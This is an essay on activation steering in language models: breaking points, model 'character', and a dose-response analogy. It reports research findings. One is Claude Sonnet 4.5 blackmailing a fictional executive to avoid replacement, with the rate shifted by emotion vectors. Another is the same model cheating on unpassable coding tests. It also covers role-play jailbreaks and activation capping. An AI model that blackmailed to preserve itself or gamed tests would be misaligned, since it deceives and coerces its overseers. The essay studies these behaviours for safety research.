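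Later models sometimes detect steering sooner. In the 2025 experiments, Anthropic added a concept to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it detected anything. With the best method, the model reported the addition before mentioning the concept in about 20% of trials. This happened only at middle strengths. Weaker additions went undetected, and stronger ones led to hallucinations or incoherent text.

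Some models also correct themselves without being asked. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked about probability while steering the model towards positions of the human body. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a much better explanation that still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of steered answers, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. It didn't restart in any of 7,892 unsteered answers.

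Self-correction was most common at strengths slightly below the point where first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Stronger steering produced repetition instead. McKenzie and colleagues found that an unsteered model also corrects itself when they start its answer with off-topic text, and does so more often than the steered one. Self-correction seems like a good sign of character because the model treats its own digression as a mistake and returns to the question, but this finding suggests that much of the effect may be a reaction to odd text already in the answer.

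McKenzie and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The share of answers in which it started over rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share in which it started over and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Instructions still had some effect on the model at strengths that had already spoiled most first attempts. The quality of those first attempts stayed about the same, though, and they warn that the prompt may only make self-correcting phrases more likely.

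### Money now or money later

A changed character must have preferences that shift but stay orderly. The clearest test of this comes from Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They built a vector from short-term and long-term answers to planning questions and used it to steer Qwen3-32B while the model gave advice about money. Each prompt asked whether to take one sum now or another later, with delays from an hour to ten years. They tested 768 combinations of sums and delays at each steering strength.

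Mráz and Shenk summarize the answers with an indifference multiple, which is how many times larger the later sum must be before the model stops preferring the immediate one. The results below are for steering at layer 40, averaged over all delays.

| Strength | Indifference multiple | Later sum that matches $100 now | Answers choosing to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | $834 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | $267 | 54.7% |
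| +128 | 1.12 | $112 | 80.4% |

An interpreter could easily call the model impatient at −128 and patient at +128. Its choices also kept a sensible pattern as the strength rose. It mostly took the money now when the wait was long and the gain small, and waited when the gain was large. Steering moved the boundary between these choices, mostly at long delays. To wait ten years, the impatient model needed a reward more than 56 times as large as the patient one did. Fewer than 1% of the answers at ±128 were unreadable.

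Mráz and Shenk also steered with random control vectors of the same length, at right angles to the original, and found no such effect. With the real vector, the indifference multiple at −128 was between 4.55 and 14.46 times the multiple at +128, depending on the layer. With the random vectors, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so the shift was small and went in either direction. Not every push of that size, therefore, produces an orderly change of preference.

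A strength of 128 was less than 70% of the typical activation length, roughly where answers broke down in the Eiffel Tower experiment. A few words are easier to keep intelligible than a page of text, so the preferences may have stayed orderly at strengths that would ruin longer writing. On a travel-planning test, moderate steering towards the long term improved the model's plans, but +128 made them worse. Mráz and Shenk think the text was probably becoming less coherent at that strength. The model at +128 therefore seems to have had clear preferences but reduced ability. On the interpretive view, that would count as the character of a less competent agent.

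The study doesn't show where the choices stop being orderly. The later sum was never smaller than the immediate one, so the experiment couldn't test whether strong steering would make the model wait ten years for less money, which would be hard to understand as patience. Mráz and Shenk also mention that the model sometimes accepts one later sum and refuses a slightly larger one. Counting such inconsistencies at each strength would directly test the interpretive view without needing a judge.

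### What a model reports and what it does

People usually expect what someone says about themselves to relate to what they do. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering changes the two together in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To measure behaviour, they had the models play two psychology games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, in which going further earns more but risks a loss. To measure self-report, they gave the models a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks.

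The researchers built steering vectors in several ways and applied each at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effects of random vectors. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people, or from broad personality profiles, affected self-report in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's own choices in the games affected behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-report. Varying the strength from half to eight times the main setting didn't remove this difference.

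Vectors made from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game appeared to move both. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed cues such as a preference for large numbers, only 32% of the vectors' effect on behaviour remained.

They then combined a behaviour vector B with a self-report vector S:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS

Here β, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, is the share given to self-report, and they rescaled the result to a standard length. With a plus sign, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, the two moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more.

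This suggests that a model can answer normally and still lack a single character, though the evidence is indirect. Kocielnik and colleagues read the answers from the model's probabilities, so they didn't test fluency. They chose their main steering strength to avoid over-steering, and text at that strength would probably be fluent.

Interpretationists look for a pattern in the behaviour as a whole and don't require a single inner state behind it, so separate internal routes don't settle the matter either. People also misjudge themselves. We can treat a timid man's boasts of daring as part of a single character because they follow a pattern. He boasts in front of people he wants to impress and boasts less when someone challenges him. Kocielnik and colleagues gave the questionnaires and the games in separate sessions, so their experiment can't show whether a steered model would adjust its account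 of itself if confronted with its own bets.

Their more damaging finding is that vectors built from a model's choices alone in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. A change of character should carry over to a second game. If steering a model to take more risks in a card game hardly affects the risks it takes with a balloon, the steering has changed how the model plays one game, not how bold it is.

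In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that what we talk to is best understood as an entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He might therefore reply that a questionnaire in one session and a card game in another belong to two quasi-agents, so neither contradicts itself. But characters would then be very short-lived, and steering for a trait would produce many similar characters instead of changing one.

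### Rival interpreters, over-reading and delirium

One objection is that interpreters disagree, so the line would depend on who is reading. Human raters and a judge model, for example, often disagreed about middling fluency scores. Dennett accepts that two interpreters may find different patterns in the same noisy behaviour and predict it equally well, and that there may be no further fact to decide between them. Davidson compares such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

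Two readers who disagree about whether a steered model is bitter or sarcastic both assume that it has a character. An experimenter could test this assumption by showing readers some of the model's answers, asking them to predict its answers to new questions, and comparing their success with that of a simple rule such as "it repeats this word". Someone would still have to decide how much better than the rule the readers must do, so the test wouldn't give a sharp cutoff. But the readers' advantage over the rule would stay high when the model turns gloomy and fall when it turns to gibberish.

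A more serious worry is that people find meaning in any fluent text. A reader who wants to see wit in "Golden Gate" as a name for a pelican will find it. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to machines too freely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares current studies of scheming AI with earlier research on ape language, and warns that we learn nothing fundamental about an actor from a character's willingness on stage to betray friends.

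*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends modest attributions of beliefs and desires to language models while urging more caution about consciousness. The question about steering requires even weaker claims, because it concerns only whether the character the model plays survives. Testing whether an interpretation predicts answers to new questions also guards against over-reading, since a generous reader can make sense of almost any answer after seeing it.

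Such a test also needs the unsteered model as a baseline. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), language models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context. A steered model whose answers are hard to predict may have been nearly as hard to predict before steering.

Finally, a delirious patient may be impossible to understand for days, but we assume that the patient's character is hidden and will return. The same holds for steering, and the case is simpler because the network is unchanged and the old responses come back as soon as the experimenter removes the vector. The interpretive view should therefore separate having a character from showing one, since the model keeps its character as a capacity even while steering stops it from showing any. That distinction would matter less if a company released a model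 with the vector permanently in place, because its users would never see the original character.

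## What sets the breaking point: the model, the direction or the method

Every steering experiment combines a model, a direction and a method, and any of them could determine the strength at which the text breaks down. If using another vector for the same trait, or another way of adding it, moves the breaking point a long way, then that point mostly reflects the vector or the method and is not evidence about the model's character.

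### One direction, four behaviours

Raising the strength step by step makes sense if a stronger push gives more of the same thing. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, set out this assumption in 2024 as two claims. The first is that scaling a concept's vector changes its intensity, so a longer vector means the concept is more strongly or more certainly present. The second is that adding vectors combines concepts, so the vector for "feedback" plus the vector for "informal" gives informal feedback. Both claims are part of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions.

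*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) offers a counterexample to each. Hewitt finds his vectors by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, which adjusts a vector in small steps to make a chosen set of responses more probable. His training objective also includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which discourages unnecessary changes to the model's probabilities.

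The first counterexample is a single direction applied at four strengths. Each strength steers for a different one of four tasks and does not affect the other three. One of the tasks is negative sentiment, in which the model must answer a request, such as writing a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop, and a judge model must rate the answer as negative. The second counterexample is a pair of vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

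Even in the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where only a softmax follows the steered activation, steering along one direction can make different words the most likely at different strengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an anger vector acts on three words, "calm", "curt" and "furious", with probabilities before steering of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and log-odds of 0, 2 and 3. "Calm" is the most likely word up to a strength of about 1.15, "curt" from there to about 2.2, and "furious" above that.

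In that model, each new most likely word must have higher log-odds than the last, so a word that has been overtaken never becomes the most likely again. A real transformer doesn't have this restriction, because the layers after the steered one can respond quite differently to a short vector than to a long one. Hewitt describes his results as evidence of this kind of non-linear processing in common language models.

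One objection is that such vectors don't arise in practice. Hewitt trained his to behave oddly, while a difference-of-means vector comes from real texts that show the trait. He replies that an average of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

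The reply is fair, but it leaves open the practical question of how often vectors made in the ordinary way have several effects. A search for a vector with four effects will find one if one exists, even if such vectors are rare. Hewitt also grants that some directions may be linear, but he claims that nobody should rely on their being linear.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested more ordinary steering vectors, made for 950 concepts with four methods in a small Gemma model. He broke each vector down into features of the kind Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was there in at most 0.4% of cases, which is no better than chance. The features could be poor descriptions of the concepts, in which case the test would fail whatever the vectors contained. Still, a vector can evidently steer towards a concept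 without containing much of the feature labelled with that concept's name.

A single direction might have several breaking points. Suppose a vector makes the text gloomy at a strength of 2, incoherent at 4 and formal at 6. An experimenter who stops at the first incoherent page will report a breaking point between 2 and 4 and never see the formal text. Some experimenters use a binary search to hit a coherence target, which assumes that coherence only falls as the strength rises. In this example, the search could settle on either side of the incoherent range.

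### Many vectors for one behaviour

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the problem that many directions can produce the same behaviour. This can happen, for example, when the directions differ only by a component in the null space, the set of directions that a later computation ignores.

Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates, so the second lies in their null space. Adding the vector (3, 0) then changes the output in exactly the same way as adding (3, 4), but the first vector has length 3 and the second has length 5. If an experimenter reports strength as the added length divided by the length of the activation, the second vector's breaking point will be two thirds higher, even though the model behaves identically.

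In a transformer, the match probably holds only for weak steering, because later layers rescale their input. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the steering vector has a useful part of length 6 and a useless part of length 8, all at right angles. After rescaling, the useful part makes up 0.0597 of the activation's length, compared with 0.0599 if the useless part were removed. If the vector is ten times as strong, the useful part makes up 0.42 with the useless part and 0.51 without it, while the original activation from the prompt makes up 0.71 and 0.86. Two vectors with nearly identical effects at low strength may therefore break the model at different points.

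### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Qualitative changes also appear with vectors that nobody designed to produce them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model when Anthropic ran the experiments. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text. They give steering strengths as a fraction of the average activation length.

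In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The table shows the share of runs in which the model blackmailed Kyle.

| Vector | Strength −0.05 | No steering | Strength +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
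| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

These steering vectors are small. A vector a twentieth as long as the activation, added at right angles to it, turns it by about 3 degrees, while the Eiffel Tower experiment needed a strength of about half the activation's length for its concept to appear in the text. The scenario partly explains the difference. A model that already blackmails in a fifth of runs is near the point where its choice changes, so a small vector can make blackmail more or less likely, whereas an ordinary question gives a model no reason to mention the Eiffel Tower.

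With the anger vector, blackmail instead peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and declined at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Steering against calm at −0.1 often had the same result. Sofroniew and colleagues think that extreme anger disrupts the model's planning.

The blackmail rate fell because the model had switched to a different misdeed. The message to the company is grammatical, suits the situation and is easy to understand as an act of rage. On a graph, though, the rates look like the rise and fall that other experimenters saw when their text broke down. Taking the peak as the edge of the usable range would set the limit for anger at 0.025, although the model was still writing purposeful emails at 0.1. The blackmail tests stop at that strength, so they don't show where the text collapses.

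The same study shows that steering along two directions can change a model's behavior equally but disturb its writing to different degrees. The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast, and it could cheat with a shortcut that worked only on the test data. It cheated in 30% of unsteered runs. With the desperate vector at +0.05 or the calm vector at −0.05, it cheated every time.

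The published example of steering toward desperation reads like normal, methodical work, with no visible emotion. The example steered against calm is full of capital letters and half-finished thoughts ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."), and such traces generally increased with strength. A coherence judge would probably score the agitated version lower, so steering with the calm vector would fall below a given coherence threshold at a lower strength, even though both steered models had done the same thing. The direction therefore helps set the breaking point, because the loss of coherence depends on what else the vector changes besides what the experimenter wanted.

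### Pushing a model out of its usual role

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that corresponds to this role in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, including a jester, a lawyer and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. The axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average when it plays the characters.

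They then steered the models away from the assistant end and asked questions such as "Who are you?" after a prompt that assigned a job. Unsteered models usually took the job but still identified as AIs. With moderate steering, they began to claim human backgrounds. As an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.

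With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma both shifted to a theatrical, mystical style. Qwen, as a debugger, called itself C-17 and said that it prayed to "the god of the code". The name answers the question and the prayer relates to the job, so the reply still shows some sort of character. At high enough strengths, output quality declined, as it does in other experiments.

As steering along this axis gets stronger, the model goes from an AI with a job to an invented person and then, in some cases, to a mystic before the text deteriorates. These are different characters, not increasing amounts of one trait. The direction leads away from the AI character, and what replaces it depends on which other characters the model can play.

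Distance from the assistant is also a poor measure of damage. Lu and colleagues compared how far prompts moved a model along the axis with how often it then answered harmful requests, and found a moderate correlation, between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon, both intact characters, were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, coding and writing requests kept them near the assistant end, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. In one such conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." The reply was fluent, which shows that a model can lose the character its developers intended without steering and without any loss of coherence that a judge would notice.

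### A limit taken from the model's own answers

To prevent this drift, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping. They measure how far an activation extends along the axis and intervene only if it falls short of a threshold:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation h extends along it, and τ is the threshold. With τ = 10, an activation that reaches 14 stays as it is, because the smaller of 4 and 0 is 0. An activation that reaches 6 gets 4 units of v added, which brings it to 10. The strength therefore varies by token and is often zero. Capping a single layer was not enough, so the method caps 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

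To set the cap, Lu and colleagues measured how far activations extended along the axis in 912,000 samples, in which the models either answered as themselves or played other characters. They tried four percentiles of that distribution, and the 25th gave the best balance. It is also close to the average for the model's ordinary answers.

Capping at that level cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests) by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. Among the methods discussed here, this is the clearest case of a large change in behaviour with no measured loss of capability.

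This limit is less arbitrary than a pass mark of 50 or 85, because it is based on what the model normally does. But someone still chose the percentile by weighing safety against test scores. The cap also protects one particular character, the assistant. An activation below it may belong to an angel, a demon or a mystic, so crossing the threshold shows that the model has departed from the assistant but not whether it has broken.

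The normal range isn't fixed even for one model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tested the published caps for Qwen3-32B in other languages and found that thresholds set in English do not transfer. The test compares the model's average ordinary state in each language with the English cap. If that average is below the cap, the intervention would keep pushing a model that is behaving normally in that language.

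### Differences between models

The most direct comparison of breaking points across models is an informal blog post, bamdad's *Same recipe, different curves*. Bamdad used the same procedure to make vectors for formality, sentiment and verbosity in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and expressed steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

In Qwen2.5-7B, formality peaked at a strength of about 0.04 to 0.055, then reversed as the text degenerated. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept rising until coherence broke, and the best usable strength was the last one before that, about 0.197. Llama needed steering 3.6 times as strong as Qwen did. Qwen's reversal came with the loss of coherence, whereas the anger result in Claude was a separate change of character that happened earlier.

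The two models also behaved differently beyond the usable range. The scores below are the share of correct answers on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU at 0.284 | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K at 0.284 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

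Qwen's score of zero probably means it no longer produced readable answers, because a model that had only forgotten facts would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. At a strength of 0.044, by contrast, its MMLU score was slightly higher than without steering, but its mathematics score had dropped from 0.54 to 0.47.

Mistral looks the sturdiest of the three models because its formality vector was faulty. When bamdad repeated the extraction on different samples of the data, the vector differed each time and sometimes pointed the opposite way. The cosine similarity between repeats, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. The vector was noise, so it neither made Mistral formal nor did much harm. Mistral's sentiment vector was stable, with a similarity of 0.95, and it worked.

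The accidental push was more than a quarter as long as the activation and pointed in what amounts to an arbitrary direction, but it lowered Mistral's score by only about five points on each test. This suggests that length alone doesn't break a model, and that pushes do more damage in directions that the later layers respond to. It fits with Mráz and Shenk's finding that random control vectors hardly changed Qwen3-32B's choices about money, although their test measured preferences rather than damage.

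The comparison is weak evidence about models, though, because it has only one vector for each combination of model and concept. bamdad claims only that such differences exist. The formality vectors for Qwen and Llama were made from 69 pairs of texts, and when 30% of the pairs were left out, the similarity between repeats fell to between 0.55 and 0.64. Some of the gap between Qwen and Llama may therefore come from one vector being less noisy than the other.

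Lu and colleagues offer firmer evidence that models differ, but in which character appears rather than in the steering strength at which it breaks. Characters varied along nearly the same main direction in all three of their models, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between models. Yet steering away from the assistant most often produced humans in Qwen and nonhuman names in Gemma, and an even mix of the two in Llama.

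Model size also matters. Auto Steer reduced accuracy less in Llama 70B than in Llama 8B, and larger models wrote better steered summaries. But a model can hold up well under steering either because it takes on the new trait and keeps its abilities or because it resists the change. Llama 3.3 70B showed some of this resistance, sometimes interrupting itself to return to the question.

A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, predicts that adding a single vector may soon fail on stronger models because they will resist it. The argument rests on an analogy with people, for whom a weak push of this kind might feel like an intrusive thought that they don't act on. If so, the usable range would shrink in more capable models, because the strength needed to change the character would approach the strength that ruins the text. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 count against this for now, since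 pushes one-twentieth the length of the activation were enough to reverse its behavior, but the prediction concerns stronger models.

### Changing the method

Even with the same model and vector, an experimenter can choose when to add the vector, how much of it to add at each token, and whether to rotate the activation instead of adding the vector. Each of these choices can move the breaking point.

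Capping adds the vector only when a condition holds. Other researchers scale the strength up when they detect unwanted behaviour and down when they don't. Both methods reduce steering on inputs that don't need it, whereas ordinary steering affects those inputs too. This helps most when the aim is to prevent something rare. A model that should be cheerful in every answer would need steering all the time, so these methods would help little.

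Steering only the opening of an answer can affect the rest, because each new token depends on the text so far and the unsteered model continues what the steered tokens began. Finlayson and colleagues obtained a full refusal by steering a single token. In *Generation Collapse*, steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while keeping the intended effect.

The breaking point should be higher for a one-word answer than for an essay, even with the same model and vector, because steering more tokens gives the text more opportunities to fail. If each steered token had a 1% chance of sending the text into a loop, independently of the others, about 90% of answers would still be intact after 10 steered tokens, but only about 13% after 200. The real chances surely aren't independent or constant, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

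The emotion study may show how the method affects the strength a model seems to tolerate. To test Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues steered only the words describing an activity and read the answer from the probabilities of two letters. They used a strength of 0.5, ten times the strength that was enough to make blackmail common when they steered throughout the run. The two strengths aren't directly comparable, because the preference test steered several middle layers and didn't generate long text that could break down. But someone who saw only the numbers would think the model tolerated far more steering in the preference test.

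Setting the strength token by token also addresses failures that occur because the same push suits some inputs and not others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) tries to explain this variation by describing a concept as a central axis surrounded by sectors, where activations in sensitive sectors respond to steering and those elsewhere do not. If this is right, no single strength suits every prompt, and an average breaking point mixes inputs that fail early with inputs that barely react.

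Adjusting the strength has produced only modest measured gains so far. When Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, it gained them only three percentage points, and even the best possible strength for each token failed almost a fifth of the time. At least on that task, most of the failures were not caused by a badly chosen strength. They counted only Chinese tokens, so the result doesn't show a gain at equal coherence.

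Rotation, used in place of addition, turns the activation but keeps its length, whereas adding a vector also lengthens it. For example, if an activation has length 1, adding a vector at right angles to it that turns it by 63 degrees stretches it to 2.24, while rotating it by the same angle leaves its length at 1.

The next layer rescales its input, so it receives the same input from the rotated activation as from the lengthened one. But its correction is added to the activation at its original length, so the same correction turns the longer activation less. A correction of length 0.3 at right angles to the activation turns the rotated one by about 17 degrees and the lengthened one by under 8. Rotation therefore makes it easier for later layers to pull a disturbed activation back towards a normal region, which Finlayson and colleagues found they tend to do, but also easier for them to undo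 the steering.

Rotating too far can erase the prompt's contribution at a layer in one step. A 90-degree rotation removes everything that pointed in the original direction, whereas adding a vector, however strong, leaves some trace of the original activation. So the geometry gives a reason to expect less damage at moderate angles, but it doesn't show how much more of a trait rotation would produce at the same coherence.

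Using a better vector is the best-documented way to get more of a trait at a given level of quality. SPLIT, the training method of Xu and colleagues, clearly beat a difference-of-means vector on a combined score for trait and quality, and Hewitt claims the same general advantage for vectors found by gradient descent. The non-identifiability result suggests one reason. If many vectors have the same effect at low strength, training can search among them for one with smaller useless or harmful components.

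### How much each of the three explains

No one has varied the model, the direction and the method together using a single test of coherence, so any estimate of how much each one matters is rough. When strength is measured relative to the length of the activation, the best figures come from bamdad's small comparison. Switching the model from Qwen to Llama multiplied the best usable strength for formality by 3.6. Within Qwen, the best usable strength was 0.055 for formality and 0.087 for sentiment, a factor of 1.6.

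Those two numbers probably understate how much the direction matters, because both come from mild changes of style with vectors that worked. In more extreme cases, a noise vector did little harm to Mistral at a strength beyond the usable range of both other models, and summaries steered towards toxicity broke down before any toxicity appeared. The direction also determines how the model's character changes before it breaks, which neither the model's size nor its tolerance for long vectors predicts. For example, the anger vector took Claude from blackmail to a public outburst over a range of strengths in which the desperate vector only produced more cheating.

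The method's effect is the hardest to express as a multiplier, because capping and early-token steering change how much of the text is steered. At the same nominal strength, steering ten tokens applies a different dose from steering two hundred. Differences in method are therefore the most likely source of large disagreements between papers. They are also the easiest source to remove, if experimenters report which tokens and layers they steered and how long the answers were.

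My reading of these results would be circular if it assumed that the character itself played no part. There is a way to check.

A prompt can ask for the same character without a vector. When Sprejer and colleagues prompted Llama 8B to be educational, it lost no accuracy, but steering it to be educational reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Bas and Novak found that Llama 3.1 8B also played public figures such as Marie Curie far better when prompted than when steered. In those cases the model could sustain the character, and the breakdown came from the steering. A breaking point would be a limit on the character only if prompts, better vectors and gentler methods all ruined the text before producing the same character.

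## The comparison with drug doses

Choosing a steering strength is similar to choosing a drug dose. A small dose has no visible effect, a larger one works, and a still larger one does harm. Patients also differ, so a dose that suits one may poison another. Pharmacologists therefore measure benefit and harm as two separate curves, much as researchers studying steering have to measure trait expression separately from coherence and capability.

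Some steering researchers already use the vocabulary of drugs and medicine. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compare small increases in steering strength to the dose-response curves of pharmacology and toxicology. *Persona Dosing*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), lets a user request a trait at a chosen intensity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* compares steering a model towards evil during training, to make it resist the trait later, to giving it a vaccine. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave two Qwen models 40 steering vectors that the models could administer to themselves, and in some runs called the vectors drugs.

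None of these papers seems to calculate a drug-style safety margin for a steering vector or discuss the philosophical debate about drugs that alter personality. Those parts of the comparison are new here, and the arithmetic is rough.

### Benefit and harm as two curves

The usual formula for a drug's effect is the Hill curve, which pharmacologists have used since 1910:

E = Emax · Dⁿ ÷ (ED50ⁿ + Dⁿ)

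Here D is the dose, E is the effect, and Emax is the largest effect the drug can produce at any dose. ED50 is the dose that produces half of Emax, and n sets how steeply the curve rises. If a painkiller has an ED50 of 10 milligrams and n = 2, a dose of 2.5 milligrams gives 6% of the maximum relief, 10 milligrams gives 50%, 20 gives 80% and 40 gives 94%.

At small doses the curve is so flat that the drug seems to have a threshold, although the formula has none. At large doses it levels off, typically because the drug already occupies nearly all its receptors. According to *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025), a large n makes the curve nearly a step at the half-maximal dose.

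Pharmacologists also use ED50, the median effective dose, for the dose at which half of patients show a stated benefit. The median toxic dose, TD50, is the dose at which half show a stated harm. Dividing one by the other gives the therapeutic index:

therapeutic index = TD50 ÷ ED50

An index of 10 does not guarantee a safe dose, because it compares only the middles of the two curves. Suppose the painkiller has a TD50 of 100 milligrams, and the shares of patients helped and harmed both follow Hill curves with n = 2. The dose that helps 99% of patients is then about 99 milligrams, which harms about half of patients. Pharmacologists therefore sometimes compare the dose that harms 1% of patients with the dose that helps 99%. Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has such a narrow margin that doctors check its level in the patient's blood.

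### Dosing a model

Several features of drug treatment also apply to steering. Doctors often scale a dose to body weight, and *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) similarly sets steering strength as a fraction of the typical contrast between the model's activations for different categories of clinical notes. It also reports how many answers the steering changed, so that readers don't mistake a dose too weak to act for a drug that doesn't work.

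Experimenters also search for a steering strength much as cancer researchers search for a dose in early trials, who raise the dose until side effects become unacceptable. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tests strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, with only five questions per setting. It then searches around the best strength in steps of 0.1 and chooses the one with the most trait expression among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

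Jin and colleagues use a small trained network as a controller. It moves the activation in three steps, computing a new direction at each, and a setting called flow time determines how far it goes. They measure trait expression at several settings on ten questions, fit a curve, and use it to find the setting that should give a requested score. On ten new questions, the average score missed the request by 4.7 to 6.2 points out of 100, depending on the model. However, 6 to 14 of the 28 requested scores for each model were outside the range its curve could reach. Traits also differ in potency. In a further-trained version of the Qwen controller, a score of 60 required a flow time of 1.22 for evil but only 0.61 for hallucination.

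Prompts vary in their response to steering, as patients vary in their response to a drug. McKenzie and colleagues found that first attempts at an answer were mostly either on topic or completely derailed, with few in between. An average score of 30 out of 100 therefore reflects how many answers derailed more than how bad a typical answer was. TD50 is also based on how many patients are harmed, since it is the dose that is toxic to half of them. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a steering strength that worked for one prompt was too strong for another.

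Side effects appear well inside the usable range. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, using only strengths at which the text hadn't degenerated. It scored every answer on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

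One pattern, in which the model becomes more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. Some side effects were also asymmetric. In a small Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Within the usable range, the scores changed almost linearly with strength, so a side effect usually grows along with the intended effect, and an experimenter can't avoid it by stopping just short of some threshold.

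The placebo effect has a counterpart in steering. When Black and Bloom told the models they had taken a drug but added no vector, the models often acted intoxicated anyway. So some of a steered model's behavior after it reads the name of its "drug" is role-play prompted by the name. With real vectors, the models often dosed themselves so heavily that they could no longer call the tool that removed the effect, and the researchers had to add a monitor, which they called a trip sitter, to remove it for them.

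### A rough therapeutic index

Calculating an index for a steering vector requires a trait score and a measure of damage at each strength. bamdad's comparison of small models comes close to providing both. In Llama-3.1-8B, formality rose up to a relative strength of 0.197. At 0.284, the model's MMLU score had fallen from 0.58 to 0.36, two thirds of the way to guessing, so the model must have lost half its advantage over guessing at some lower strength. If formality rose in roughly a straight line, it reached half of its maximum effect at about 0.1, and the index is probably below 3. This estimate would change if formality rose unevenly, and it applies to only one vector in one model.

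Jin and colleagues' results show whether the index is above or below 1, but not its size. Their table gives the highest average trait score that ordinary difference-of-means vectors and their own controller each reached while average coherence stayed at 75 or more.

| Trait | Llama 8B: vector | Llama 8B: controller | Qwen 8B: vector | Qwen 8B: controller | Gemma 4B: vector | Gemma 4B: controller |
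|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 43.0 | 3.3 | 71.5 | 21.2 | 68.9 |
| Sycophancy | 63.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 |
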